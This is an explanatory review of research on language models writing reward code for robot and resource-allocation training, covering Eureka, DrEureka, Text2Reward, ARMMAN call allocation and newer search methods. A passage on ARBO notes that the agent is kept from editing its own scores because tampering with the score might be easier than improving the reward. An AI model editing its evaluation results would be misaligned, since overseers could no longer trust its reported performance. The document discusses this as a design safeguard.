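Templates make the code easier to check. Because the weights are non-negative and the cost function is lowest at the target, the model can't reverse the sign of a term, and people have already balanced the sizes of the terms. A reader can concentrate on whether a term is missing and whether each target is sensible. Both faults that appeared without the description step, the missing handle and the level torso, are easy to find this way. But somebody has to write a new template for every type of robot.

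### How well the first drafts worked

Xie and colleagues tested Text2Reward on 17 manipulation tasks, seven from ManiSkill2 and ten from Meta-World, another set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. On 13 of them, policies trained on the generated code matched or beat policies trained on expert code in success rate and speed of learning. The researchers tuned the training settings for the expert rewards and kept the same settings for the generated ones, which gave the expert code an advantage. They averaged the results over five training runs with different random seeds.

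The tasks were also easier than they sound because four of the seven ManiSkill2 instructions include the condition for success, in some cases naming the simulator's variable. The faucet instruction, for example, states that the task is finished when the handle's `qpos` (joint position) exceeds its target. This leaves the model little to interpret. The results are therefore better evidence that GPT-4 could shape a reward for a well-defined goal than that it could work out the goal from ordinary language.

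Generated reward code can also beat expert code by solving a slightly different task. For opening a cabinet door, the expert reward has a final stage for holding the door still. The code that the language model wrote with an example left that stage out, and the policy learned faster. Under the stated success condition, a door that has opened far enough counts as a success even if it is still swinging.

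The other simulated tests used two robots, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. No expert reward functions existed for most of the behaviours tested, so the researchers watched 100 rollouts of each and agreed on which succeeded.

| Robot | Behaviour | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Move forward | 100% |
| Hopper | Front flip | 99% |
| Hopper | Back flip | 100% |
| Ant | Move forward | 94% |
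| Ant | Lie down | 98% |
| Ant | Wave leg | 95% |

These numbers are high, but the people who built the system also judged it. If all 100 rollouts came from one policy, as the description suggests, they measure how consistently that policy behaves and not how often the method produces a good one. (The ambiguity over which way up the Ant should lie is a separate problem.)

The back flip's 100% success rate is puzzling given its reward code. The main reward is the absolute value of the foot joint's rotation speed. It is the same in either direction, and a Hopper could earn it by waggling its foot. The only term that depends on direction rewards forward travel and penalises backward travel ten times as heavily. Nothing in the code favours a backward flip over a forward one. Perhaps the Hopper's body makes the backward flip easier to learn, or perhaps the judges were lenient. We can't tell from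 the success rate whether the model translated "back" into code at all.

Xie and colleagues also transferred policies to a real Franka Panda arm, which picked up a cube and stacked one cube on another. A camera system estimated the cubes' positions, which the policy needs as input. The paper shows images and videos of successful runs but gives no success rate, so transfer is possible, but we don't know how reliable it is. All of these results come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models probably write code that crashes less often, but their first drafts may still reward the wrong thing.

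### One reward function, line by line

Ma and colleagues print an example of Eureka's code for a hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. The printout mixes an early draft with the lines that later replaced parts of it, so both versions are visible. The revised total is

total = 0.5 · rotation + 0.3 · distance − 0.2 · angular velocity penalty

**Rotation.** The code multiplies the object's orientation q by the goal orientation g, number by number, and adds up the results. It then calculates

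d = |q · g − 1| / 2 and rotation = exp(−30d)

When the two orientations match, q · g is 1, d is 0 and the reward is 1. The reward falls to about 0.60 at 30 degrees from the goal and about 0.01 at 90 degrees. The early draft used 20 instead of 30 in the reward formula, which gave about 0.05 at 90 degrees. Raising it to 30 makes the reward more precise near the goal but leaves even less to learn from when the object is far from it.

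The calculation may also have a fault. Simulators usually store an orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers, and the quaternions q and −q describe the same orientation. If an object is exactly on target but the simulator returns the quaternion with the opposite sign, q · g is −1, d is 1, and the reward is almost zero. The orientation formula that Ma and colleagues use in their version of Language to Rewards avoids this problem because it gives the same result for both signs.

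**Distance.** Let m be the distance in metres from the object to the nearest fingertip. In the revised code, the distance reward is exp(−10m), which is 0.61 at 5 centimetres and rises as the fingertip gets closer. The next line limits the reward to between 0 and 1, which has no effect because it is already in that range. The early draft used m itself as the distance reward and added it to the rotation reward. The sign was wrong, so the draft as printed rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object. The effect was small, because a distance of 5 centimetres added only 0.05 to the total, while a perfect rotation added 1.

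**Angular velocity penalty.** This term belongs to the revision. Let ω be the object's rotation speed. The penalty is 0 when ω is at most 0.5, and above that it is

exp(−5(ω − 0.5))

This expression is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster. It is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, at ω = 0.6 and exp(−5), or about 0.007, at ω = 1.5. The next table gives the total when rotation and distance are both at their maximum of 1. For comparison, the last column replaces the penalty with 1 − exp(−5(ω − 0.5)), which grows with speed.

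| ω | Penalty as printed | Total as printed | Total with a growing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.6 | 0.607 | 0.679 | 0.721 |
| 1.0 | 0.082 | 0.784 | 0.616 |
| 1.5 | 0.007 | 0.799 | 0.601 |

The reward for an object spinning at 1.5 is almost the same as for one below the threshold, and clearly higher than for one at 0.6. The code therefore discourages moderate rotation, and a policy that already spins the object faster than the threshold can escape the penalty by speeding up. Someone who checked only the names and the minus sign would conclude that the code discourages fast rotation, because it subtracts a variable called `angular_velocity_penalty` from the total and the comment above that variable uses the same words.

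If the goal was to discourage fast spinning, this is a coding error. It may come from Eureka's prompt, which suggests using functions such as the exponential to keep terms within a fixed range. The pattern exp(−temperature × gap) works well for a reward because a smaller gap then earns more. The model may have reused the pattern for a term that it then subtracts, so that smaller values are penalized more.

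The error may not have hurt the result. If ω is in radians per second, an object turning at 0.5 needs more than six seconds for half a turn. A task that rewards reaching one target orientation after another favours faster turning, so a working penalty might have produced a worse policy. Eureka's search keeps whichever code scores best on the fitness function, so it may keep the broken penalty over a working one. The misleading name can still cause trouble when Eureka reports the average value of each term after training, because a value near zero for this penalty could mean that the object turns slowly or that it spins very fast.

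### What a reader can check before training

Xie and colleagues took between half an hour and ten hours to train a single policy in ManiSkill2, and they suggest checking what the reward code means before training to save some of that time. Much of this checking requires only arithmetic.

Identical reward code can have different effects for different objects because their positions may be measured in different units. Text2Reward's printed samples for a cabinet door and a cabinet drawer, both written without an example, each add 0.4 times the joint position minus its target. The environment description doesn't state a unit for joint position, but simulators normally measure a hinge in radians and a slide in metres. In those units, opening the door by 90 degrees adds about 0.63 to the reward at each step, while pulling the drawer out by 30 centimetres adds 0.12.

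A reader can check a sign by changing one quantity in the desired direction and seeing whether the total reward rises. Eureka's early distance term fails this test. The correct sign can also depend on what a word in the instruction means. When Yu and colleagues told the four-legged robot to moonwalk, the model made it travel backwards with its feet also swinging backwards, which is ordinary backward walking. After the user explained that the feet should look as if they were moving forward, the model changed the swing from −0.2 to 0.2. To catch the error, a reader would have needed to know what a moonwalk is and what a positive swing means in this interface.

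Ranges matter most in staged code, where finishing the task should normally earn more reward than any amount of progress towards it. In the staged Lift Cube function, an unfinished attempt can earn at most 3 per step and success earns 5, so the order is right. In the Pick Cube function with the copied numbers, success earns 2.25, and an unfinished attempt can in principle earn almost as much. For a term like the angular velocity penalty, testing one value below the threshold, one just above it and one far above it is enough to reveal the problem.

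A term's influence depends on how much it changes between the behaviour a person wants and the likely alternatives, so the term with the largest weight isn't always the most influential. In the summed Lift Cube function, lifting has a weight of 0.4 and grasping has a weight of 0.2. But the lifting weight multiplies a height in metres, so raising the cube all the way to the goal adds only about 0.07 per step, compared with 0.2 for grasping it. An arm that grips the cube and leaves it on the table already collects most of the available reward.

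This kind of arithmetic can also raise a false alarm. The largest term in the door and drawer code is a bonus of 1 whenever the handle is still, whether or not anything is open. An arm that never touches the door collects the bonus at every step, while an arm opening the door loses it for as long as the door moves, so the code appears to reward doing nothing. Yet Xie and colleagues list the cabinet door among the tasks where generated code beat the expert's, and they found that code written without an example did better there than code written with one. If the printed sample is typical of the code they trained on, the agent learned to open the door despite losing the bonus. Whether opening the door earns more reward overall depends on how long it takes, how strongly training discounts later rewards, and how slow a movement the simulator still counts as "static". A reader can estimate the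 combined effect by running the reward code on two short recordings, one of an arm opening the door and one of an arm standing idle, and comparing the discounted totals.

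## Safety, fairness and other aims the instruction leaves open

Reward code can correctly reward what a person wants and penalize what they don't, yet still trade one aim against another in a way they would reject. Someone who asks a robot arm to put a mug on a shelf probably also wants it not to bang the mug down or take too long, though the instruction mentions neither. The language model selects which of these aims to include and sets a numerical weight for each.

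### A weight is an exchange rate

Suppose the model includes speed and gentleness. It charges the arm for each second it takes and for the force with which the mug lands:

reward for the run = −(seconds) − w · (newtons)

A quick arm takes 2 seconds and lands the mug with 8 newtons. A gentle arm takes 5 seconds and lands it with 2.

| w | Quick arm | Gentle arm | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −5.2 | −5.8 | Quick |
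| 0.5 | −6.0 | −6.0 | Tie |
| 0.6 | −6.8 | −6.2 | Gentle |

The ranking flips at w = 0.5 because the gentle arm takes 3 seconds longer but applies 6 newtons less force. The weight w is therefore the number of extra seconds worth taking to avoid one newton. Few people could state that number, and the word "gently" doesn't specify it. The word may lead to a force term in the code, but at w = 0.4 the arm still bangs the mug down.

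Some compromises never score highest, whatever the weight. An arm that takes 4 seconds and sets the mug down with 5 newtons of force beats the quick arm only if w is above 0.67, and beats the gentle arm only if w is below 0.33. Someone who prefers this compromise needs a different kind of rule, such as "as fast as possible, but never above 5 newtons".

### A safety instruction for real robots

It is easy to leave safety out of the instruction when the robot is simulated, because nothing breaks. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended Eureka to policies that run on real robots, and its prompt includes a safety instruction. For a four-legged robot, the task sentence specifies a forward speed of exactly 2.0 metres per second. The safety instruction adds that the policy will run on a real robot and should be steady, with the torso level at a height of about 0.34 metres and the legs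 moving smoothly within their joint limits. The language model writes one reward function that covers both the task and the safety requirements. Ma and colleagues considered adding safety terms to finished reward code instead, but a badly scaled term could have made the robot too cautious.

Without the safety instruction, the robot learned to run on three feet with its hip dragging on the ground. This gait was slightly faster in simulation, at 1.83 metres per second against 1.70 with the instruction, and the fitness function gave it a higher score because it measured only speed. On the real track, the robot trained without the instruction fell face-first at the starting line, while the one trained with it averaged 1.21 metres per second.

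The model had not ignored safety when nobody mentioned it. Its reward was

exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25 · (change in action) − 0.25 · (rotation speed of the body)

where v is forward speed. The code it wrote with the instruction multiplies five terms, for speed, torso height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. If both versions measure the change in action in the same way, a change of 1 costs 0.25 in the first and at most about 0.10 in the second, so the code that failed penalised jerky movement more heavily. It lacked any term for posture. In the other version, a torso ten centimetres too low loses 39% of the whole reward at every step.

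The researchers had supplied the correct height themselves. In a later prompt, for balancing on a ball, they also suggested a scale of about 0.00001 for any torque penalty. The experiment is good evidence that the model can turn stated safety requirements into code that balances them, but weaker evidence that it can identify the right requirements.

A language model can change even a stated requirement when it writes the reward code. For a robot hand that turns a cube, the prompt specifies about 0.25 radians per second "for safety" but allows faster turning. The printed code gives a reward of 0.25 for turning at that speed and 0.88 for turning five times as fast, so it encourages the faster turning that the prompt only allowed. Ma and colleagues comment that the policy gets no explicit reward for turning faster, which is true of their fitness function but not of this code. The prompt also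 calls for a smooth policy, but the code has no term for smooth finger movement or for effort, whereas the human-written reward penalises both torque and work.

### Letting the model choose the physics

A safe reward function isn't enough for a real robot, because no simulator matches reality exactly. Engineers often use domain randomisation, which means training the policy in simulations where friction, mass and other physical quantities are drawn at random from set ranges. The policy may be unprepared for real conditions if these ranges are too narrow, but widening them can make the task too hard to learn.

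DrEureka has the language model choose the ranges. A script first tests the policy trained on the new reward code, changing one physical quantity at a time and recording the range over which the policy still succeeds. The model receives these ranges, decides which quantities to vary and usually picks narrower limits, giving a reason for each. For example, the policy trained to run coped with changes in gravity of up to 1 metre per second squared along each axis, and the model chose a limit of 0.2 to represent slight slopes.

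The table shows the average speed on the real five-metre track.

| Reward function | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 |
| Model | None | 1.21 |
| Model | Human | 1.35 |
| Model | Model, average of 16 versions | 1.66 |
| Model | Model, best of 16 versions | 1.83 |
| Model | Model, without the tested ranges | 0.09 |

With the same human-designed randomisation, the model's reward function and the human one did about equally well, so most of the improvement came from the model's choice of physics randomisation. That choice depended on the tested ranges, without which 15 of the 16 policies moved so dangerously that the researchers scored them as zero. The average result is fairer than the best policy's result, because finding the best policy meant running all 16 on the robot. Ma and colleagues had no way to choose among policies before running them, which they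 list as a limitation and which is also a safety problem.

With the language model's design, the robot hand turned the cube by 4.67 radians in 20 seconds on average, compared with 3.24 with the human design. But the hand dropped the cube after about 16 seconds on average with the language model's design, and held on for all 20 with the human one. The four-legged robot also balanced on a yoga ball, a new task with no human design for comparison. It stayed on for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, with a person holding it on a level leash, and for over four minutes outdoors.

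### Dividing help among people

When an agent allocates help to people, the weights in its reward code determine who gets less. Two studies examine this with restless bandits, which model many people who each move between better and worse states over time, whether or not anyone helps them. At each step, a planner must choose which few to help.

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, and its health workers phone some of them to keep them listening. Its standard reward counts every listening mother equally. Behari, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini Pro write candidate reward functions from instructions to favour particular groups (*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, 2024). The model then receives the distribution of listening mothers across groups under each candidate and picks the candidate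 that seems to fit the instruction best.

For each of 16 instructions, the researchers also wrote their own reward and used it to score the results. On a scale where 0 means phoning people at random and 1 means training on the researchers' reward, the standard reward scored 0.57 and the model's code scored 0.93. These results come from a simulation based on data from 7,668 mothers. The researchers stress that everyone would still receive the automated messages, and that the method would allocate only extra calls.

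The high average hides large differences in the weights. One instruction favours the oldest mothers, and the paper prints three reward functions for it.

| Reward function | Oldest mother listening | Any other mother listening | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' | 2.1 | 0.1 | 21 |
| Model's first version | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Model's revised version | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

All three favour the oldest mothers, so they all arguably follow the instruction. But when calls are scarce, a ratio of 21 could send nearly every call to one group, while a ratio of 1.2 might change who gets a call only in close cases. In this example, the revision moved the model's reward function further from the researchers' weights.

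The model also chose a different group than the researchers intended for an instruction about "technically challenged" mothers. The researchers meant women who use a husband's or relative's phone. The model's first reward function also favoured illiterate women and those who take calls in the evening. Its revision covered only women who use their husband's phone and are linked to certain health organisations. On average, only 6% of the features in the final code for this instruction were ones the researchers had used. Behari and colleagues conclude that ambiguous instructions may need human input, and they want health experts to monitor who benefits.

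*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) looked at instructions that name two groups, such as "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". The word "and" can be read in two ways. If the code multiplies the conditions, only mothers who are both poor and older earn any reward. If it adds them, a mother in only one group earns 1 and a mother in both earns 2. Even with the right reading, Behari's method sometimes chose reward code that helped one named group a lot and harmed the other, although other candidates were better for both.

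The generated reward function also affected groups that the instruction didn't mention. When the instruction was to prioritise mothers with low incomes, highly educated mothers listened less than before. Income and education are correlated, so moving calls towards one group took them from another. A health worker who checked only whether poorer mothers benefited would have missed this.

### An explicit rule for weighing groups

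In Verma and colleagues' method, the language model still writes the candidate reward functions but no longer makes the final choice. A separate program scores each candidate on every aim and combines the scores by a rule that the user picks. The example below uses three candidates with invented scores for two groups.

| Candidate | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
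| A | 10 | 1 | **11** | 10 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 10 | **21** | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The utilitarian rule selects A, which has the highest sum, the Nash rule selects B, which has the highest product, and the egalitarian rule selects C, where the worse-off group does best. None of these rules is correct in general, but each makes the trade-off explicit, and someone who dislikes that trade-off can change the rule.

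Users can also add the aim of avoiding changes in the benefits to other groups. The program then measures how far the distribution of benefits across a category such as education level has moved from the distribution under the standard reward. Verma and colleagues compared this with adding the same request to the language model's prompt. Their simulation had 2,100 mothers and 210 calls at each of 12 steps.

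| Who makes the final choice | Request to protect other groups | Summed gain for named groups | Shift in other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model | Yes | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Explicit rule | No | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Explicit rule | Yes | 15.4% | 0.099 |

When the language model made the choice, the extra request eliminated the gain for the named groups and barely reduced the side effects. With the explicit rule, side effects fell by about two thirds. The named groups also gained slightly more, which is odd because adding a restriction would usually reduce their gain. Perhaps the longer prompt led the model to write better candidates.

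The rule still requires trusting the model. In the main version, the program scores each aim using another reward function that the model wrote for that aim alone, so a misreading of "low income" could affect the scores as well as the candidates. Protecting the existing distribution also assumes that it was already fair. And because ARMMAN's data include few phone calls, the researchers had to make up the effects of calling, so the results show how the selection method behaves but can't be used to estimate how many mothers it would help.

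### Rewards for agents that work together

When several agents share a task, the language model also has to divide the reward among them. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two simulated cooks make and deliver soup. The team earns 20 points per soup and nothing for intermediate steps. The language model writes a program that gives each cook an additional reward. If only the cook who delivers the soup earns this additional reward, the cook who passes the ingredients has little to learn from.

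For two cooks, the study measures this imbalance as

Δ = |S₁ − S₂| / (|S₁| + |S₂|)

where S₁ and S₂ are the cooks' total additional rewards. Equal totals give 0, and if one cook gets everything, Δ is 1. The model sees this figure when it writes new candidates, along with measures of how closely the two cooks' rewards and actions are related. The search then selects candidates on team points alone.

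| Kitchen layout | Team points only | With the model's final rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 381 |

Relative to the starting score, the gains were largest where the cooks most need each other. In Forced Coordination, where they have to pass items to each other, the imbalance also fell. But Urgun and Gungor compare their rewards only with the bare team score, and almost any sensible reward for intermediate steps might have helped. They also pick the best of eight candidates and report the spread across test episodes rather than repeated training runs, so it is hard to know how much of the gain was luck.

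Selecting candidates by team points guards against cooks that collect additional rewards without making soup, but it doesn't protect anything the points leave out. If two candidates deliver the same number of soups, the rule ranks them equally, even if one gives a single cook nearly all the additional reward. That is harmless when both cooks are programs, but the same rule would be a poor way to divide work or pay among people.

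### Has reward engineering come to an end?

In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that writing rewards by hand is becoming obsolete, especially for groups of agents. In their view, reducing a phrase like "collaborate efficiently" to a weighted sum loses meaning that a language model can recover from what it has learned about collaboration. They also expect language models to revise rewards as agents change, and they claim that objectives stated in language are aligned with human intent "by default", partly because people can read and approve them.

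They are right about the labour. Booth and colleagues found that people are often bad at choosing weights too, and in every study above a language model wrote useful reward code in a fraction of the time an expert would probably need. The Overcooked results also add to the multi-agent evidence, which Su and colleagues call limited, although they still lack a comparison with expert rewards.

The claim about alignment by default is much less convincing. An agent still trains on numbers, so the language model has to translate the instruction into them, a step Su and colleagues call lossy. In the ARMMAN study, the instruction to "favour the oldest mothers" led to a ratio of 21 in the researchers' reward and 1.2 in the model's. A manager could approve that instruction without having approved either ratio. By default, the running robot dragged its hip. A plain request to protect other groups did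 little until Verma and colleagues built it into the selection rule.

Su and colleagues concede much of this in their limitations section, where they write that models can produce unsafe rewards and that the same wording may lead to substantially different reward functions. Their remedies include safe templates, separate checks and human approval, all of which require someone to decide what counts as safe. They also treat the result stated in their title as unproven, and propose five experiments to test their claims.

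### What to specify and what to leave to the model

A person should specify whatever depends on what people want, because training can't reveal it. Most people can't state a weight, but they can compare outcomes. Someone who would wait 3 extra seconds, but not 10, for the mug to land with 2 newtons of force instead of 8 puts w between 0.5 and about 1.7 seconds per newton. Anyone can check the model's weight against that range before training starts.

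Limits that the robot must never exceed, such as a maximum force or torque, need a separate check on the trained policy. A penalty in the reward doesn't guarantee them, because the policy will still exceed a limit if the extra speed earns more reward than the penalty subtracts. The person should also describe where the policy will run, since the choice of simulated physics depends on it.

The language model can make design choices when a simulator test can expose a bad one. These choices include which intermediate steps to reward, what shape each reward term should have and, within tested limits, how much to vary friction or mass.

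For decisions about people, someone responsible for them should choose how to combine their interests and what baseline counts as fair. That person should also ask for results for every group the data can distinguish, including groups the instruction doesn't mention.

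## Searching for better reward code with a measure of success

A simulator can test many of the choices that a person leaves to the language model. The simplest way to use it is to have the model write many reward functions, train a policy on each, and keep the reward function whose policy scores highest on a fitness function, which gives a numerical measure of success. People write the fitness function, so the search depends on their judgement and corrects the language model only on what that function measures.

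### Eureka's procedure

Eureka set the pattern in 2023, and most later systems change only a few of its steps.

1. The language model receives the instruction and the environment code and writes 16 reward functions, each independently of the others.
2. The system trains one policy on each reward function that runs.
3. The fitness function scores the policies, and the system keeps the reward function behind the best one.
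4. A script writes a reward reflection for the winner. This text lists the value of every reward term, and of the fitness function, at about ten points during training.
5. The model reads the winning code and its reflection, then writes 16 revised versions for the next round.

One run trains up to 80 candidates, with up to 16 in each of five rounds. Ma and colleagues made five separate runs for each environment, for a total of up to 400 candidates per environment. A run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

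The prompt includes instructions for interpreting the reflection. The model should rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, and rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes during training. In one run, which trained a robot hand to turn an object, the success score climbed from 0 to 9.29 while the only reward term levelled off at about 0.34. The model judged the term mostly adequate and added a penalty for fast rotation, and the next round scored 10.43.

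The new penalty shrinks as the object speeds up, which is the same fault as in Eureka's printed sample code. The search still accepted it because the fitness function only measures how often the object reaches its target.

### Why write sixteen at once

If each reward function the model writes has a 50% chance of crashing, the probability that all 16 in a round crash is 0.5¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000. Even if the chance of crashing is 80%, at least one of the 16 will run 97% of the time. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, the first round contained at least one working reward function.

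Sampling is a weaker defence against misreadings. The 16 drafts come from the same model and instruction, so a misreading can appear in nearly all of them. If each draft has a 95% chance of containing it, there is a 44% chance that all 16 do. When a draft avoids the misreading, the search keeps it only if the fitness function gives it the highest score.

Chance also tends to raise the top score more in a larger batch. Eureka trains each candidate once, and two training runs on identical reward code can end with different scores. If 16 candidates were equally good and their scores followed a normal distribution, the top score would on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. Ma and colleagues retrained each final reward function five times before reporting a result, which keeps lucky runs from inflating the published scores. However, each round of the search may still have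 picked a lucky candidate over a better one.

### Reading the 2023 results

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka with GPT-4 on 29 simulated tasks, nine from a general robotics collection (Isaac Gym) and 20 that require two robot hands (Bi-DexHands). They report that Eureka's reward functions beat the benchmarks' human-written ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

The first number seems to include ties. According to the paper's text, Eureka did better than or about as well as the human rewards on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 others. That is 24 of 29, or 83%.

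The second number needs a common scale, because the Isaac tasks measure different things, such as speed or the number of targets reached. The human-normalised score is

(method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

where "sparse" is the result of training directly on the fitness function and "human" is the result of training on the human-written reward. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, reran Eureka with the newer GPT-4o, and two of their tasks show how the scale behaves.

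| Task | Sparse | Human | Eureka | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 0.14 | 6.75 | 5.77 | 0.85 |
| Cabinet, success rate | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 6.86 |

The human reward for the cabinet barely works, so the denominator is only 0.07 and a moderate success rate produces a huge normalised score. Ma and colleagues limited every task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging so that a few such outliers could not dominate the result.

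The benchmark designers had tuned the training settings to suit the human rewards, and Ma and colleagues left those settings unchanged, which probably put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka chose from up to 400 candidates, while each task had only one finished human function. That function had presumably been revised too, but nobody recorded how often. The claim that Eureka's rewards are better than expert rewards therefore applies only to the particular functions that came with the benchmark.

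Ma and colleagues also scored each of the five final training runs by its best checkpoint, the highest of ten measurements spread over training, and then averaged the five scores. A policy that reached 90% success halfway through and then fell to 40% would count as 90%. They scored the human rewards the same way, but Eureka's training curves were less smooth on the two-handed tasks, so the rule may have helped Eureka more.

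Two ablations (tests that remove one part of a system) support the design of the loop. In one, the model received only the fitness scores, not the values of the reward terms. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, and by much more on tasks with many variables. In the other, the model wrote 32 reward functions in a single round, which did worse than two rounds of 16, so feedback between rounds helped more than extra guesses in the first.

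Eureka's best-known result is a simulated hand that spins a pen. The search produced a reward function for turning the pen to random orientations, and Ma and colleagues first used it to train a policy. They then continued training with the same reward function on a fixed sequence of orientations that together made up a spin. The hand then completed many spins in a row. A policy trained on the sequence from scratch couldn't complete one, and neither could the policy from the first stage alone. The language model wrote the reward function, but people designed the two stages and chose the sequence of orientations.

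### Reward functions that disagree with the human ones

To check whether GPT-4 was reproducing human reward code with cosmetic changes, Ma and colleagues calculated both Eureka's reward and the human reward for every step of a training run and measured the correlation between the two. Most correlations were weak, and some were negative. They tended to be weaker on harder tasks. One reward function for turning an object in a robot hand had a correlation of −0.26 with the human reward and a normalised score of 1.45. Another, for the cabinet, had a correlation of −0.30 and a score of 11.98.

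This is good evidence against copying. Ma and colleagues also suggest that Eureka can discover design principles that run counter to human intuition. The correlations are weak support for that, because two reward functions can disagree at every step and still train the same behaviour. Suppose an arm slows down as it carries a mug to a shelf, so that the remaining distance goes from 10 to 6, 3, 1 and 0. One reward function returns the reduction in distance at each step: 4, 3, 2 and 1. The other returns the negative of the remaining distance: −6, −3, −1 and 0. Their correlation is −0.98, although both reward moving the mug to the shelf.

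A negative correlation can also come from a mistake. The printed code for the hand starts from q · g (d below), the same comparison of object and goal orientation as in Eureka's other sample code. When the orientations match, d is 1 or −1. The code then takes the smaller of d and 1 − d, which is meant, according to a comment, to keep the value between 0 and 1. The rotation reward is exp(−0.5 × value).

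| d | Angle from the goal | Rotation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 0.78 |
| 0 | 180° | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 1.28 |
| −1 | 0° | 1.65 |

An object on target can earn 1.00 or 1.65 depending on an arbitrary sign, and an object 180 degrees off target also earns 1.00. The comment is wrong when d is negative, and that error probably makes the function usable, because on the negative side the reward keeps rising all the way to the target. If so, the policy succeeded because it was trained on negative values of d, where the faulty formula still works.

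Both reward functions in these comparisons are distinct from what the person wants. The human-written reward is one engineer's attempt to make a task learnable, so a reward that differs from it doesn't necessarily differ from what people want. A high fitness score means that the hand often reached its target orientations, but it doesn't measure how hard the fingers gripped.

### Making better use of past attempts

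Eureka discards most of what it tries. The prompt for each round contains only the previous round's winner and the reflection on it. The system stores the best reward function so far, but only to return it at the end, so even after a bad round, the next one starts from that round's winner. Most later work tries to fix this.

Gao and colleagues arrange all the reward functions in a tree, in which each new function branches off from an older one. To choose where to continue, their system, RF-Agent, moves down the tree by picking the branch with the highest value of

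Q + λ · (√(2 ln(P + 1) / C) + v)

Q is the branch's fitness, rescaled between 0 and 1 and updated as its descendants improve. P is the number of visits to the parent and C is the number of visits to the branch, so the square root favours branches that the search has rarely visited. The last term, v, is the language model's estimate of whether the code could train an expert policy. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on.

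Suppose one branch has Q = 0.6 and ten visits, another has Q = 0.3 and one visit, and v is ignored. With λ = 0.5, their values are 0.95 and 1.41, so the system tries the less-visited branch. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.67 and 0.52, so it returns to the branch with the higher Q. The model then makes one of five kinds of change: altering the structure, adjusting the weights, borrowing parts from high-scoring functions, reasoning through the chain of earlier versions, or writing something deliberately different.

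ROSKA, a 2025 system by Huang, Chang and colleagues, evolves the policy together with the reward code and keeps several strong candidates in each round instead of one. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the writing of reward code among three model roles. An Explorer looks for new ideas, a Guardian makes cautious refinements, and an Evolver recombines good reward functions. A schedule shifts the work from exploration towards refinement.

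*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores a pool of modules instead of whole reward functions. Each module has a name, a description and its own code, and the reward is a weighted sum of selected modules. In each round, the model can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules in three parallel versions of the pool. The system discards versions that score too far below the best result so far, and returns to the previous pool if none is good enough.

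A module's weight depends partly on the language model's opinion and partly on how well the module's reward correlated with the fitness score during training, allowing for a delay. Modules whose reward rose and fell with the score get more weight. The fitness function therefore influences the reward code itself. If it measures speed and the robot becomes rougher as it gets faster, a module that rewards gentle movement could lose weight.

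Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, remove most of the fixed rules. They first measured waste in a tree search similar to RF-Agent and found that, over seven tasks, 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best score nor appeared in a later prompt. In their system, ARBO, a language-model agent has a folder containing the complete record of code, scores, training curves and error messages. It searches the folder with ordinary programming tools, keeps notes on possible causes of failure, and writes the next batch of candidates. A separate program trains and scores them, and the agent can neither run that program nor edit its results. Without this separation, editing a score might be easier for the agent than writing better reward code.

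### Whether the newer searches do better

Gao and colleagues gave each method 80 candidates per Isaac task. With GPT-4o, RF-Agent's average human-normalised score was 2.68, compared with 2.00 for Eureka. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent scored 1.70 and Eureka 0.63. Liu and colleagues then compared MLREF, RF-Agent and Eureka on the same seven Isaac tasks with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and report that MLREF beat the better of the other two by 25.2%.

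These averages are not capped at 3, and the cabinet task is one of the seven tasks they include. The last column below gives the averages recalculated from the published scores without that task.

| Study and writing model | Method | All seven tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| | RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
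| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

RF-Agent keeps a clear lead with the small model and a modest one with GPT-4o. In the newer study, however, Eureka comes first. MLREF's success rate of 0.997 on the cabinet is well above the other methods' 0.701 and 0.397, but it accounts for all of the 25.2%. Applying Ma and colleagues' limit of 3 would also put Eureka first.

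Success rates on the two-handed tasks run from 0 to 1, so averages are easier to trust. Liu and colleagues used the same ten tasks as Li and colleagues.

| Method | Liu and colleagues, about 80 candidates | Li and colleagues, 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.664 | 0.792 |
| RF-Agent | 0.651 | 0.707 |
| MLREF | 0.708 | not tested |
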